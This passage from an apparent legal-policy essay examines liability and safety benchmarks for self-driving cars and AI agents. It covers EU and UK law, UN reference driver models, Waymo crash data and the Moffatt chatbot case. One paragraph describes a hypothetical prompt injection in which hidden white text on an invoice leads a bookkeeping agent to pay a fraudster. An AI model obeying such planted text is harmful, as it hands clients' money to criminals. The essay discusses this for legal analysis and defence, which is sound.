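The better case for strict liability is that a robotaxi company decides how many cars to run and where, earns the fares, holds the data, and can spread the cost of injuries over millions of trips. The child between the vans can do none of this. Strict liability would also give the company a reason to cancel trips that aren't worth the risk, such as driving an empty car past a school at home time to wait for a passenger. In a negligence case, the court looks at how carefully the car drove past the school but rarely considers whether the trip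 was necessary.

The case for strict liability is strongest when an automated car hits a pedestrian. Strict liability helps less when the car hits another vehicle, because someone still has to work out how much the other driver contributed to the crash. Strict liability could also raise the price of automated cars that are only a little safer than human drivers, as Abbott fears, though judging from the arithmetic, the effect would probably be modest. A legislature could make companies strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists and use the computer-driver test for everyone else.

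### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union has chosen product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs in a car or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. The words "put into service" should also rule out the argument Cruise could have made about Oak Street, since they include a company's first commercial use of a product it never sold.

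Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that its own updates introduce. It generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

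The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect was likely may be enough.

Suppose the driverless taxi had turned across the cyclist's path and broken her wrist in Lyon, and was new enough for the directive to apply. She would argue that people are entitled to expect a taxi not to do this. To decide what people may expect, a judge would probably consider what a careful driver would have done, and so would in effect apply the conduct test. But if companies spend years telling the public that their cars are safer than human drivers, the public may become entitled to expect more than a careful driver's standard.

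The directive compensates for death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not for purely financial loss. It would not help the school whose AI agent ordered 1,000 chairs, or a cleaner whose waiver a program wrongly refused. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. If software standing in for a purchasing officer or an official causes Europeans only financial loss, they must therefore rely mainly on contract law, administrative law or national negligence law.

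## The careful and competent human driver as a measured benchmark

A regulator deciding whether to let a car onto the road must turn the idea of a careful driver into something engineers can test beforehand, because the regulator, unlike a court, can't judge the driving after the fact.

British law has long judged drivers against the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Driving below that standard is the offence of careless driving, and magistrates apply it to one person's driving on a particular occasion. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses the same standard more broadly. It requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles for assessing whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads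 in Great Britain safer with these vehicles than without them.

Automated taxis could drive exactly as well as careful people and still lead to more injuries. If fares were so low that passengers stopped taking the bus, the taxis would add millions of miles of traffic, some of it with nobody on board.

The minister can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. Section 2 was still not in force in the official text of August 2026, and the government expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of 2027.

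### Three candidate standards

The Law Commissions, the bodies that review the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, had suggested three possible standards in the review that led to the Act. An automated vehicle would have to:

1. match the safety of a careful, competent person at the wheel;
2. match someone who never causes a "fault accident", meaning one for which the driver is to blame;
3. beat the average human driver on safety overall.

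According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), all respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. Beyond that they disagreed, and the commissions left the choice to ministers.

The average driver is the easiest of the three to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose people have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and impaired and distracted drivers have 60 of them while covering a fifth of the miles. Everyone else has 40 crashes over the other four-fifths, which is equivalent to 50 over the full distance. A fleet that had 90 crashes over the full distance would be safer than the average driver but almost twice as dangerous as the careful ones.

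A standard based on a driver who is never at fault in a crash is oddly both strict and lenient. Software would fail it after a single blameworthy crash, but crashes that someone else started would not count, even those an alert driver would easily have avoided.

A previous government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, with 56% of respondents in favour and 39% against. In June 2026 the department proposed the same standard in its draft statement. The Act allows a level "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful drivers, and the department proposed equivalent for two main reasons. First, nobody had defined a higher standard, and many of the behaviours people suggested for one were the same as those they suggested for careful driving. Second, a higher standard might add to the international requirements and delay vehicles that would already prevent injuries. The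 second reason is better, but it depends on the vehicles being as good as careful drivers, which somebody still has to check.

### Ten principles and no number

The draft has ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

- follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
- stay under control;
- anticipate hazards;
- adapt to the road and the weather;
- behave predictably;
- improve safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
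- take particular care around the people most at risk;
- respond safely to the emergency services;
- drive itself only within the limits of its design;
- take account of the territory where it operates.

The last of these is stricter than it sounds, because under it any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A company therefore shouldn't be able to meet the standard by showing that its cars crash less often than a population that includes drunk drivers.

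Some people had asked for a number instead, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a safety record matching the safest few per cent of them. The department's first objection was that this would take too much data. Some arithmetic supports it. If human drivers cause one death every 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death before a statistician could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need 120 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates would take less time, but probably still longer than the minister has to decide.

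The department also doubted that it could set a fair target. Risk varies between types of road, there is little local data, and some police forces have had trouble collecting collision data. Vehicles are also authorised before they go on the road, so their collision figures are not yet available when the decision is made.

A benchmark based on behaviour avoids these problems because an examiner can observe behaviour in simulation, on a track or in traffic. It also matches how people think about good driving. In six public workshops, participants mostly described careful drivers by what they do rather than how rarely they crash, and one participant suggested using the advanced driving test. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped to adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, when it assesses lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and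 competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The weakness of this approach is that a driving test relies partly on what an examiner can assume about people. A learner who handles a roundabout and a hill start well probably also knows not to drive into a flood. Software that handles both may lack that understanding, and it may fail in a situation that nobody thought to test. The department says that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers and the roads will become safer, but that follows only if the tests catch the rare failures. As a second check, the Act requires the minister to monitor the fleet and publish an annual report on it.

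### What respondents objected to

The department asked for evidence before drafting the principles and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Its summary lists three broad complaints about the standard.

The Department for Transport reports that some respondents thought this benchmark too low. They argued that matching careful humans implies accepting the current number of deaths, and that it is unambitious for machines that can see further than people and never get distracted. They suggested alternatives such as "10 times safer" than human drivers. The objection about deaths is partly a misunderstanding, because careful drivers cause a disproportionately small share of deaths, but the objection about capabilities is harder to answer.

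Others said that nobody knows what "careful and competent human driver" means. A few observed that case law contains no absolute standard for careless driving, and so none for careful driving either. Courts have managed without one for decades, but they judge one driver at a time and can hear argument about each, whereas an engineer has to know in advance what driving will meet the standard.

A third group thought humans were the wrong comparison. People vary, while software may make the same mistake in the same situation every time. Several industry respondents wanted the government to rely on the safety evidence that new UN rules would require.

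One suggestion for a higher standard was that automated vehicles should perceive and respond to a hazard in less than 1.6 seconds, the time that courts reportedly accept as reasonable for a human driver.

### UN Regulation No. 185

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems and a parallel global technical regulation. The new rules cover systems that let drivers look away from the road until the car signals them to take over, as well as systems that need no driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

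The regulation requires these systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but it describes this as a general concept and sets no single pass mark. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, and keep reporting on how the vehicles perform after sale.

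GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance on what the comparison with a human involves. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, including any national differences. They may use several approaches, and none is presumed to be better. GlobalAutoRegs notes that Britain proposed wording in May 2026 that would name two, one based on behaviours and the other on a reference driver. Allowing different approaches is sensible while nobody knows which is best, but it means the approving authority has to judge each company's chosen method as well as its car.

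Reports differ on when the regulation takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to do so within roughly a month of the June vote. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the UNECE working party behind the proposal gave January 2027, which matches the formal notice. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will enter into force six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object by then. There are 62 parties, so blocking it would take 13 objections, which is unlikely because the countries that voted in June were unanimous.

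The global technical regulation has no single starting date. It belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, and each country has to put it into effect through its own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Unlike the 1958 agreement, the 1998 agreement does not allow a car approved in one country to go on sale in the others without further checks.

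The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still make sense for vehicles without driver controls, which should help other companies avoid the trouble Google had because its car had no brake pedal.

### The first reference driver model

An earlier regulation, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), defines the careful driver numerically. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. An engaged system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help decide what is preventable, an annex describes two mathematical models of a human driver, called reference driver models. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the crash was preventable, and the software should have avoided it too.

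The regulation calls them performance models 1 and 2. When another car cuts in, Model 1 works like this:

1. It ignores the other car as long as the car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane, since all drivers wander a little.
2. Once the car goes beyond that, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. Its braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop on a dry road.

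It brakes only if it would otherwise reach the other car within two seconds, and it never steers.

Suppose an automated car is doing 60 km/h on a motorway when a car doing 30 km/h pulls out of a slow queue just ahead. The closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. The automated car can avoid a collision without stopping if it slows to 30 km/h before the gap closes.

The driver in Model 1 starts braking after 1.15 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres in that time. It shrinks by another 4.5 metres while the braking builds up, and the closing speed falls to about 6.1 metres per second. Full braking then takes 6.1² ÷ (2 × 7.6), or about 2.4 metres, to bring the closing speed to zero. Software that has the same brakes but reacts in 0.2 seconds differs only in how much the gap shrinks before braking starts.

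| Distance closed | Model 1 | Software reacting in 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Before braking starts | 9.6 m | 1.7 m |
| While braking builds up | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| At full braking | 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| Gap needed | 16.5 m | 8.6 m |

The software and the modelled human driver both avoid the crash if the gap is 20 metres, and both crash if it is 5 metres. At 12 metres, the software slows down with more than 3 metres to spare, while the modelled driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 28 km/h. The benchmark therefore classes the crash as unpreventable, although the software could have prevented it. If a manufacturer sold slower software that crashed at 12 metres, it could say that a competent and careful human would have crashed too.

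In the annex, the drafters say they expect software to prevent some of the crashes that are "unpreventable" by human standards. The regulation also requires a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. Read literally, the slower software would fail that requirement, or at least any software that crashed when it was able not to would. But the models are only guidance and the requirement has no numerical threshold, so an authority that wanted to rely on it would have to work out what the system was capable of.

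A separate, binding rule for cut-ins does set a numerical limit. At this closing speed, the system must avoid a crash if the gap is more than about 8.7 metres when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. This figure is not directly comparable with Model 1's 16.5 metres because the rule measures the gap later. It applies only if the other car has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 6 metres in that time, so the limit corresponds to a gap of nearly 15 metres when the movement began. That is closer to what a quick human could manage than to what the software in the example can do.

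### A model that anticipates

Model 2 predicts whether the paths of the two cars will cross, and compares the gap between them with a safe distance and a shorter unsafe distance, both calculated from their speeds. When the gap is longer than the safe distance, the model does nothing. As the gap shrinks towards the unsafe distance, it brakes gently and then harder, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². If a crash is close, it brakes at up to 6 m/s².

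With one car at 60 km/h and the other at 30, Model 2 begins to brake when the gap falls below about 46 metres. At 40 metres it brakes at about 1.8 m/s², which passengers would notice but probably not mind. At that distance it treats the paths as crossing if the other car's sideways movement would bring them together within about six seconds. If the cars are 1.5 metres apart sideways, a drift of 30 centimetres a second is enough, and drivers often drift that fast without changing lanes.

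### Both models against 38 real drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared the models with people. They used recordings from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. They narrowed 685 recorded cut-ins to 38 near-crashes in which the volunteer braked and avoided hitting a vehicle that had pulled in front.

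The researchers reconstructed each event on a computer and removed the volunteer's braking, so the car continued at a constant speed. They then let each model take over. With no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

Model 1 crashed in three of those 24. It never braked in four of the 38 events, none of which ended in a crash. In the other 34 it usually braked later than the volunteer had, with a median delay of half a second. Its response time is 1.15 seconds, which is shorter than the 1.6 seconds that courts reportedly allow. It brakes late mostly because the 1.15 seconds start only once the other car has left the middle of its lane. The response time is also the same however fast the other car is moving sideways, and in all three crashes that car was moving sideways quickly. The volunteers apparently noticed something sooner, and 63% of them braked while the other car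 was still entirely in its own lane.

Model 2 avoided every crash. It braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 of the 38 events, by a median of 0.7 seconds and by more than two seconds in five of them. It once braked for a car two lanes away.

The sample is small, and it isn't a sample of exemplary drivers. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and careful drivers may be better at avoiding near-crashes. If these drivers were average or worse, Model 1 looks even worse, because a competent and careful driver should have outperformed them. The selection may also have favored better drivers, since the researchers excluded people who had been distracted and everyone in the final sample had avoided a crash. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so excluding those can't explain much.

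A benchmark can do harm by being too lenient or too strict. If an authority uses Model 1, it may approve software that crashes where ordinary drivers would have braked in time. Model 2 may be too strict. If a car wobbles towards the lane marking, straightens, and then cuts in two seconds later, Model 2 has room because it slowed for the wobble, although a careful human would have had no reason to slow down. Software that copied Model 2 might brake for every wobble, which would irritate its passengers and surprise the drivers behind, though some of the people who answered the British government would welcome a standard above human level.

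The regulation says that manufacturers and authorities can take guidance from either model. A manufacturer with slow software would presumably prefer Model 1.

Olleja and colleagues suggest making the models respond faster when a situation is more urgent. They also recommend considering a model, developed at Waymo, of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. This driver reacts when other road users do something unexpected, so the model can in principle ignore a car that drifts a little and still respond quickly to one that swerves.

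### Fleet averages and single acts

A reference driver is a standard for judging whether a careful person would have avoided a particular crash. Companies more often publish comparisons between their cars' crash rates and those of human drivers.

Waymo's researchers found that its vehicles, over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025, had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They also had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which also used Waymo's data, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The Department for Transport cites both sets of figures as evidence that current self-driving vehicles are safer than the average driver, but notes that the figures come from one company in another country.

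They probably have fewer serious crashes than careful drivers too. In the earlier example, careful drivers would have had 50 serious crashes where the whole population had 100, and an 85% reduction from 100 leaves 15. Careful drivers' true share of crashes is uncertain, but it would have to be very small to reverse the result. The reduction also appears for pedestrians and cyclists, which matters because a fleet could have a good average while moving risk from its passengers to people on foot. The figures don't show whether every group benefits equally. Several people who wrote to the department worried that sensors might miss wheelchair users or small children, and a fleet could do badly with either group without much effect on its pedestrian total.

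An average can also hide things no careful driver would do. American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymos had repeatedly driven past stopped buses, and Waymo recalled its software to fix this. The cars didn't hit anyone, so a count of injuries would not include these incidents. It also would not include the times Waymos entered closed lanes on Highway 101, before California barred them from its freeways. Under the first British principle, which requires vehicles to follow traffic law, an examiner could have failed the software for passing one stopped bus.

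A single dangerous act is more serious when software commits it, because every car with the same software may repeat it. If one Waymo drives past a stopped school bus, the others may do the same at the next similar bus, whereas we can infer little about other human drivers from one person's mistake. The error may not appear in the fleet's injury figures if its cars have rarely encountered children stepping out from behind buses.

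A good average safety record is therefore a poor defence to a charge about a particular failure. Courts don't excuse a surgeon for leaving a swab in a patient just because the surgeon's other operations went well, and Widen and Koopman would not excuse a car maker on that ground either. UN Regulation No. 157 contains both a test of average risk and a test for individual collisions. It defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a competently and carefully driven car, but its rule about preventable collisions applies to each collision.

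The opposite mistake is to treat one bad act as proof that the whole fleet is dangerous. If a regulator had taken every Waymo off the road because of the school buses, most passengers would have gone back to cars driven by people. By the company's figures, human drivers would have caused about 100 serious-injury crashes for every 15 the withdrawal prevented. A regulator can usually do better by restricting the fleet where the fault occurs until the company fixes it, for instance by keeping the cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day.

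## Applying reasonable-person tests to AI agents

Driving is easier to measure than most human work. A regulator can define a careful driver mathematically, using distances and reaction times, but nobody has a formula for a careful bookkeeper or a sensible reader of small print. When an AI agent does office work, courts will therefore have to use the reasonable-person standard. The law uses that standard for several purposes, and each changes in a different way when software does the work.

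Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' bills, and the agent has checked 10,000 invoices without a mistake. Then an invoice for £18,400 arrives, apparently from the mill that sells flour to one client, a bakery. The logo and the amount look right, but the bank account is new and the sender's email address has a letter missing. A clerk would have phoned the mill, but the agent pays the invoice. The bakery's money goes to a fraudster, and the bakery wants the firm to replace it.

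### Care, knowledge and words

The best-known use of the reasonable-person test is to judge whether someone took enough care. The test works for software as well as for people, but a court has to decide whom or what to compare the software with. A careful clerk, a careful accountant and a better piece of software might each handle an invoice differently.

Reasonable-person tests also determine what someone should have known. Suppose the mill had emailed its customers in March to warn them that someone was impersonating it. Nobody would blame a clerk who joined the firm in June for missing that email, but the agent could open every message in the firm's mailbox. If a court treats the agent as knowing whatever it could open, the firm has to answer for the contents of perhaps 60,000 emails. If only the messages it opened count, the firm has a reason to let it open very few. A fairer rule would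 treat the agent as knowing what a careful search before this payment would have found. Software can search a mailbox for the mill's name in about a second, so a court could expect a more thorough search from the agent than from the clerk. The court would still have to decide whose knowledge matters, as the judges in *Quoine* did when they looked to the programmer.

Courts also use the reasonable person to decide how people would understand words. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a television advertisement had offered for Pepsi points, and the judge held that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, points out that the law gave the judge no tools for finding out how the teenagers in Pepsi's audience had understood the advertisement. AI agents are a new kind of reader. An agent might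 take "please treat as urgent" on an invoice as an instruction, while a clerk who has seen the phrase on many other invoices might not. It seems best to keep a human as the imagined reader unless both sides know that only software will read the message, because people could otherwise be bound by a meaning they could not have found in the text.

### Four yardsticks for one invoice

The bakery's claim depends mostly on care, and a court could measure it in at least four ways.

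| Yardstick | What the court would examine | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable person in the same role | What a careful clerk would have done | The firm pays |
| Reasonable professional | What competent bookkeepers regard as good practice | The firm pays if good practice is to phone about new bank details |
| Reasonable AI agent of the same kind | What comparable agents would have done | The bakery loses if most of them would have paid the invoice |
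| Reasonable deployer | How carefully the firm chose, tested and limited its agent | Depends on the firm's controls |

Under the clerk yardstick, the 10,000 correct payments are no defence. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin 2024) gives a reason to use at least this standard. Some legal wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer intended, and Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no intentions for a court to find. They would therefore rely on objective standards, which the law already applies to people when liability isn't meant to depend on their private thoughts. The humans and companies behind the software would be responsible for it, much as an employer is responsible for risky staff. In their view, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. This seems right, because the bakery didn't agree to less care when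 the firm stopped employing clerks.

Like the human standard for cars, the careful-clerk standard requires no more than human ability. If the forgery would fool a careful clerk, the firm owes nothing, even if the AI agent could have exposed it by comparing the new account number with every invoice the mill has sent to the firm's clients.

The professional standard requires more of people who claim a skill. If bookkeepers usually call a number they already have before paying into a new account, the agent fell short of that standard. But the standard can also be lenient. An accountant hired to review a client's books checks a sample of invoices and isn't negligent merely because the sample missed the forged one, though that defense hardly applies to an agent that reads every invoice.

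Written standards won't settle the matter either. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American cases about technology and found that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive, while breaking one is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards mainly as evidence, partly because these standards are appearing before anyone has much experience of AI accidents. A firm that buys a certified agent can therefore cite the certification in its defense, but probably won't be immune from liability.

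Comparing the agent with others of its kind resembles Abbott's idea of judging self-driving cars against one another, and Chagal-Feferkorn's "reasonable algorithm". A court would first have to decide which agents count as the same kind. If only agents built on the same model count, the agent is in effect compared with itself and can never fail. If every bookkeeping agent on the market counts, the industry sets its own standard. Judge Learned Hand addressed that problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios for weather reports at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

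Rival agents' behaviour may also be weak evidence of what is reasonable, because the agents resemble each other so closely. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 language models for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Most models gave 24 as the answer. If five bookkeeping agents rest on models that similar, the fact that all five would have paid the forged invoice is little better evidence than if one would have. The comparison is more useful to the bakery, because the firm can't easily argue that software was incapable of stopping the payment if nine of ten rival agents would have stopped it.

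The deployer yardstick applies to the firm's earlier decisions rather than the payment, so the agent's perfect record on 10,000 invoices becomes relevant, but it is weak evidence that the agent can detect forgeries. If one invoice in 5,000 is forged, the agent would have seen only about two forgeries. An agent that misses three-quarters of all forgeries would still catch both one time in 16. The record mainly shows that the agent pays genuine bills correctly. A careful firm would have tested the agent by mixing some forgeries of its own in with the real invoices.

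Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, from a 1947 case about a barge, it is careless to omit a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of that harm (B < P × L). Suppose 200 of the 10,000 invoices gave new bank details, and a phone call about each would cost £5 of staff time, or £1,000 in total. Two forgeries of £18,400 each would cost £36,800. The calls would be worth making even if the agent could be relied on to catch most forgeries, so a firm that let it pay new accounts without them would be careless.

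The clerk and deployer yardsticks give the same result in that case. The results would differ if the firm had required the calls and tested the agent with forgeries, but the agent had skipped this one call for reasons nobody could reconstruct. A careful clerk would have phoned, so the firm would pay under the clerk yardstick. Under the deployer yardstick, the bakery would bear the loss because the firm had done what it should have.

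Selbst worries about this second result. Negligence law holds people responsible only for harm that they could have prevented by taking more care, and users often can't predict when an AI tool will go wrong. Courts normally work out what reasonable care means as a technology becomes familiar, but Selbst thinks that corporate secrecy and the speed of AI development may prevent this. The remedy would be, at a minimum, legislation that makes AI transparent and interpretable. Selbst also doesn't want users to be able to shed their duties by buying a more advanced computer and leaving its manufacturer to pay. A person who gets advice from a tool can reject it, but the bookkeeping agent acts by itself, so the firm has to take nearly all of its care beforehand.

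Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems, objects to judging companies' precautions on practical grounds. Jurors without technical training may have to decide whether the tests a company chose ten years earlier were reasonable, in a field that barely existed at the time. By then, other companies will learn little from the verdict about what to do. This objection seems fair, but it has much less force against a test that compares the software's conduct with a careful clerk's, since jurors in 2036 will presumably still know what such a clerk does about a strange bank account.

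A firm should probably be liable if its AI agent does worse than a careful clerk would, or if the firm itself is careless about a danger that a human clerk would not pose.

### Speed, hidden text and copies

Speed is one such danger. Suppose the fraudster sends 60 forged invoices in the names of different suppliers, and the agent pays them all within a minute. A careless clerk would have needed most of a day, and somebody might have noticed the shrinking balance before the clerk finished. Each of the 60 payments fails the clerk test, but the test doesn't account for the loss of the hours in which a person could have stopped them. A careful deployer would restore those hours, for instance by holding the first payment to any new account until the next day, though some suppliers would then get their money a day late.

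Courts are more forgiving of people who have to act in an emergency, because they have no time to think. A firm should also have a weaker claim to that leniency if its agent can make a hundred checks in the time a clerk takes to read the total.

Hidden text produces odder results. Suppose the fraudster intercepts one of the mill's genuine invoices and adds a line in white letters on the white page, intended for any software that reads it. The line claims that the mill has a new bank account and that the firm has already verified it. Engineers call this prompt injection. A clerk would see an ordinary invoice and pay the mill, but the agent pays the fraudster. If the agent is judged against a clerk, the firm is liable, even though the clerk would have paid correctly only because they couldn't see the hidden text. Comparing the agent with similar agents might excuse the firm, because many of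 them could fall for the same trick. A careful deployer would assume that some documents contain such traps and would keep the software that reads invoices from changing anyone's bank details. Selbst lists such security weaknesses among four complications that AI brings to negligence, because a decision that once involved only a person now also involves software that criminals can attack.

The reasonable-person test also applies to the meaning of the invoice. A reasonable human reader would not treat the white line as part of the invoice, because nobody can see it, so the firm couldn't claim that the mill's invoice contained an instruction to use the new account.

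Suppose 4,000 bookkeeping firms rent the same agent from one software company, and a fraudster discovers that it never flags an invoice marked "second reminder". If each firm pays one forged invoice for £18,400, the total is £73.6 million. Under the clerk yardstick, every firm is liable, though some may be too small to pay. Under the deployer yardstick, each firm might avoid liability because it has seen only its own agent's clean record, and a court that hears the claims one at a time could find that nobody was careless.

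The software company is better placed than any of its customers to detect and correct a fault. It may hear of the first loss one day and be able to correct every copy by the next. The reasonable person's second job, determining what someone should have known, matters most here. The company might be excused for the first loss, but not for the three-thousandth if the losses continued for a month. A test of reasonable deployment that covered only the bookkeeping firms would leave out the only party that could have seen the pattern of losses.

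### Children, novices and experts

Courts already adjust the reasonable person for some humans, and people who write about AI often borrow these adjustments.

A child usually has to be only as careful as a reasonable child of the same age. Agents resemble children in being good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. But the law is lenient partly because children can't help being young and have to grow up among other people, whereas a firm chooses to put an agent to work. American courts also tend to withdraw the allowance when a child does something normally reserved for adults, as Minnesota's highest court did in 1961 for a 12-year-old driving a motorboat. An agent that pays other people's bills is clearly doing something normally reserved for adults. The useful part of the analogy concerns parents. As with the deployer yardstick, they can be liable for careless supervision without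 being liable for everything the child does.

English courts have refused to lower the standard of care for novices. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver on her third lesson hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, though it halved the damages because the instructor was also at fault. Under this approach, it's no defence that an agent was new or that the firm was still learning to use it. A closer parallel is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), in which a junior doctor put a tube into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery and asked a senior colleague to check it. The Court of Appeal held the junior to the standard of the post, but found that asking for help had met it. An agent that passes a doubtful invoice to a human could meet the standard in the same way,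 and a court would then ask whether the human took enough care.

Experts have to use the skill they claim, and American courts can also consider that someone knows more than most people. If the agent had read the mill's warning in March, it would make sense to judge the payment in light of that warning, even though few clerks would have remembered it. The analogy to human experts is misleading if a court infers one skill from another. A person who can check 300 invoices an hour in nine languages has almost certainly learned to be suspicious of a new bank account. An agent with the same speed and languages may not have, so those abilities are not a reason to trust it to detect forgeries and don't prove that it could have spotted this one.

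### Moffatt's refund

Few courts have had to choose between these standards. The best-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,630, applied within a week of the first purchase, and didn't get the discount.

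The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a company to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate and not misleading. Formally, that standard judges the deployer's conduct. But Air Canada provided no information about what sort of chatbot it was, and the tribunal didn't discuss how anyone had tested it. It found a lack of care because the chatbot was wrong and the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website over another. This is close to judging the answer itself, as a court might judge a misinformed employee's answer. A company that presented test records might have had a better chance. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot also had to be reasonable. The tribunal held that it was, and didn't expect customers to check one page against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

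Air Canada said it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member replied that, "in effect", this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The case is famous for this separate-entity argument, but Air Canada may never have made it in those words. News reports presented the tribunal member's wording as the airline's own, and a California Senate committee quoted one of those reports when it considered how to ban the argument.

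### California's banned defence

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from using the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (section 1714.46(b), as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). If the bakery were in California, the ban would apply to both the bookkeeping firm and the company that built the agent.

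The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this defence. Business groups feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about how an AI system had behaved, which might be relevant to whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, a later analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

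The bookkeeping firm still has other defenses. It can't argue that the agent acted alone, but it can make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen the agent skipping a phone call. It can also blame the bakery if the fraudster got in through the bakery's email. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes the bill's author calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail." The bill is simple, but its main value is probably in preventing years of litigation over whether software can take the blame, since it doesn't set a standard of care or make one easier to prove.

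### Colorado's repealed duty

Colorado tried to write a standard of care into a statute. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination by software in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. A company that followed the Act's detailed requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care.

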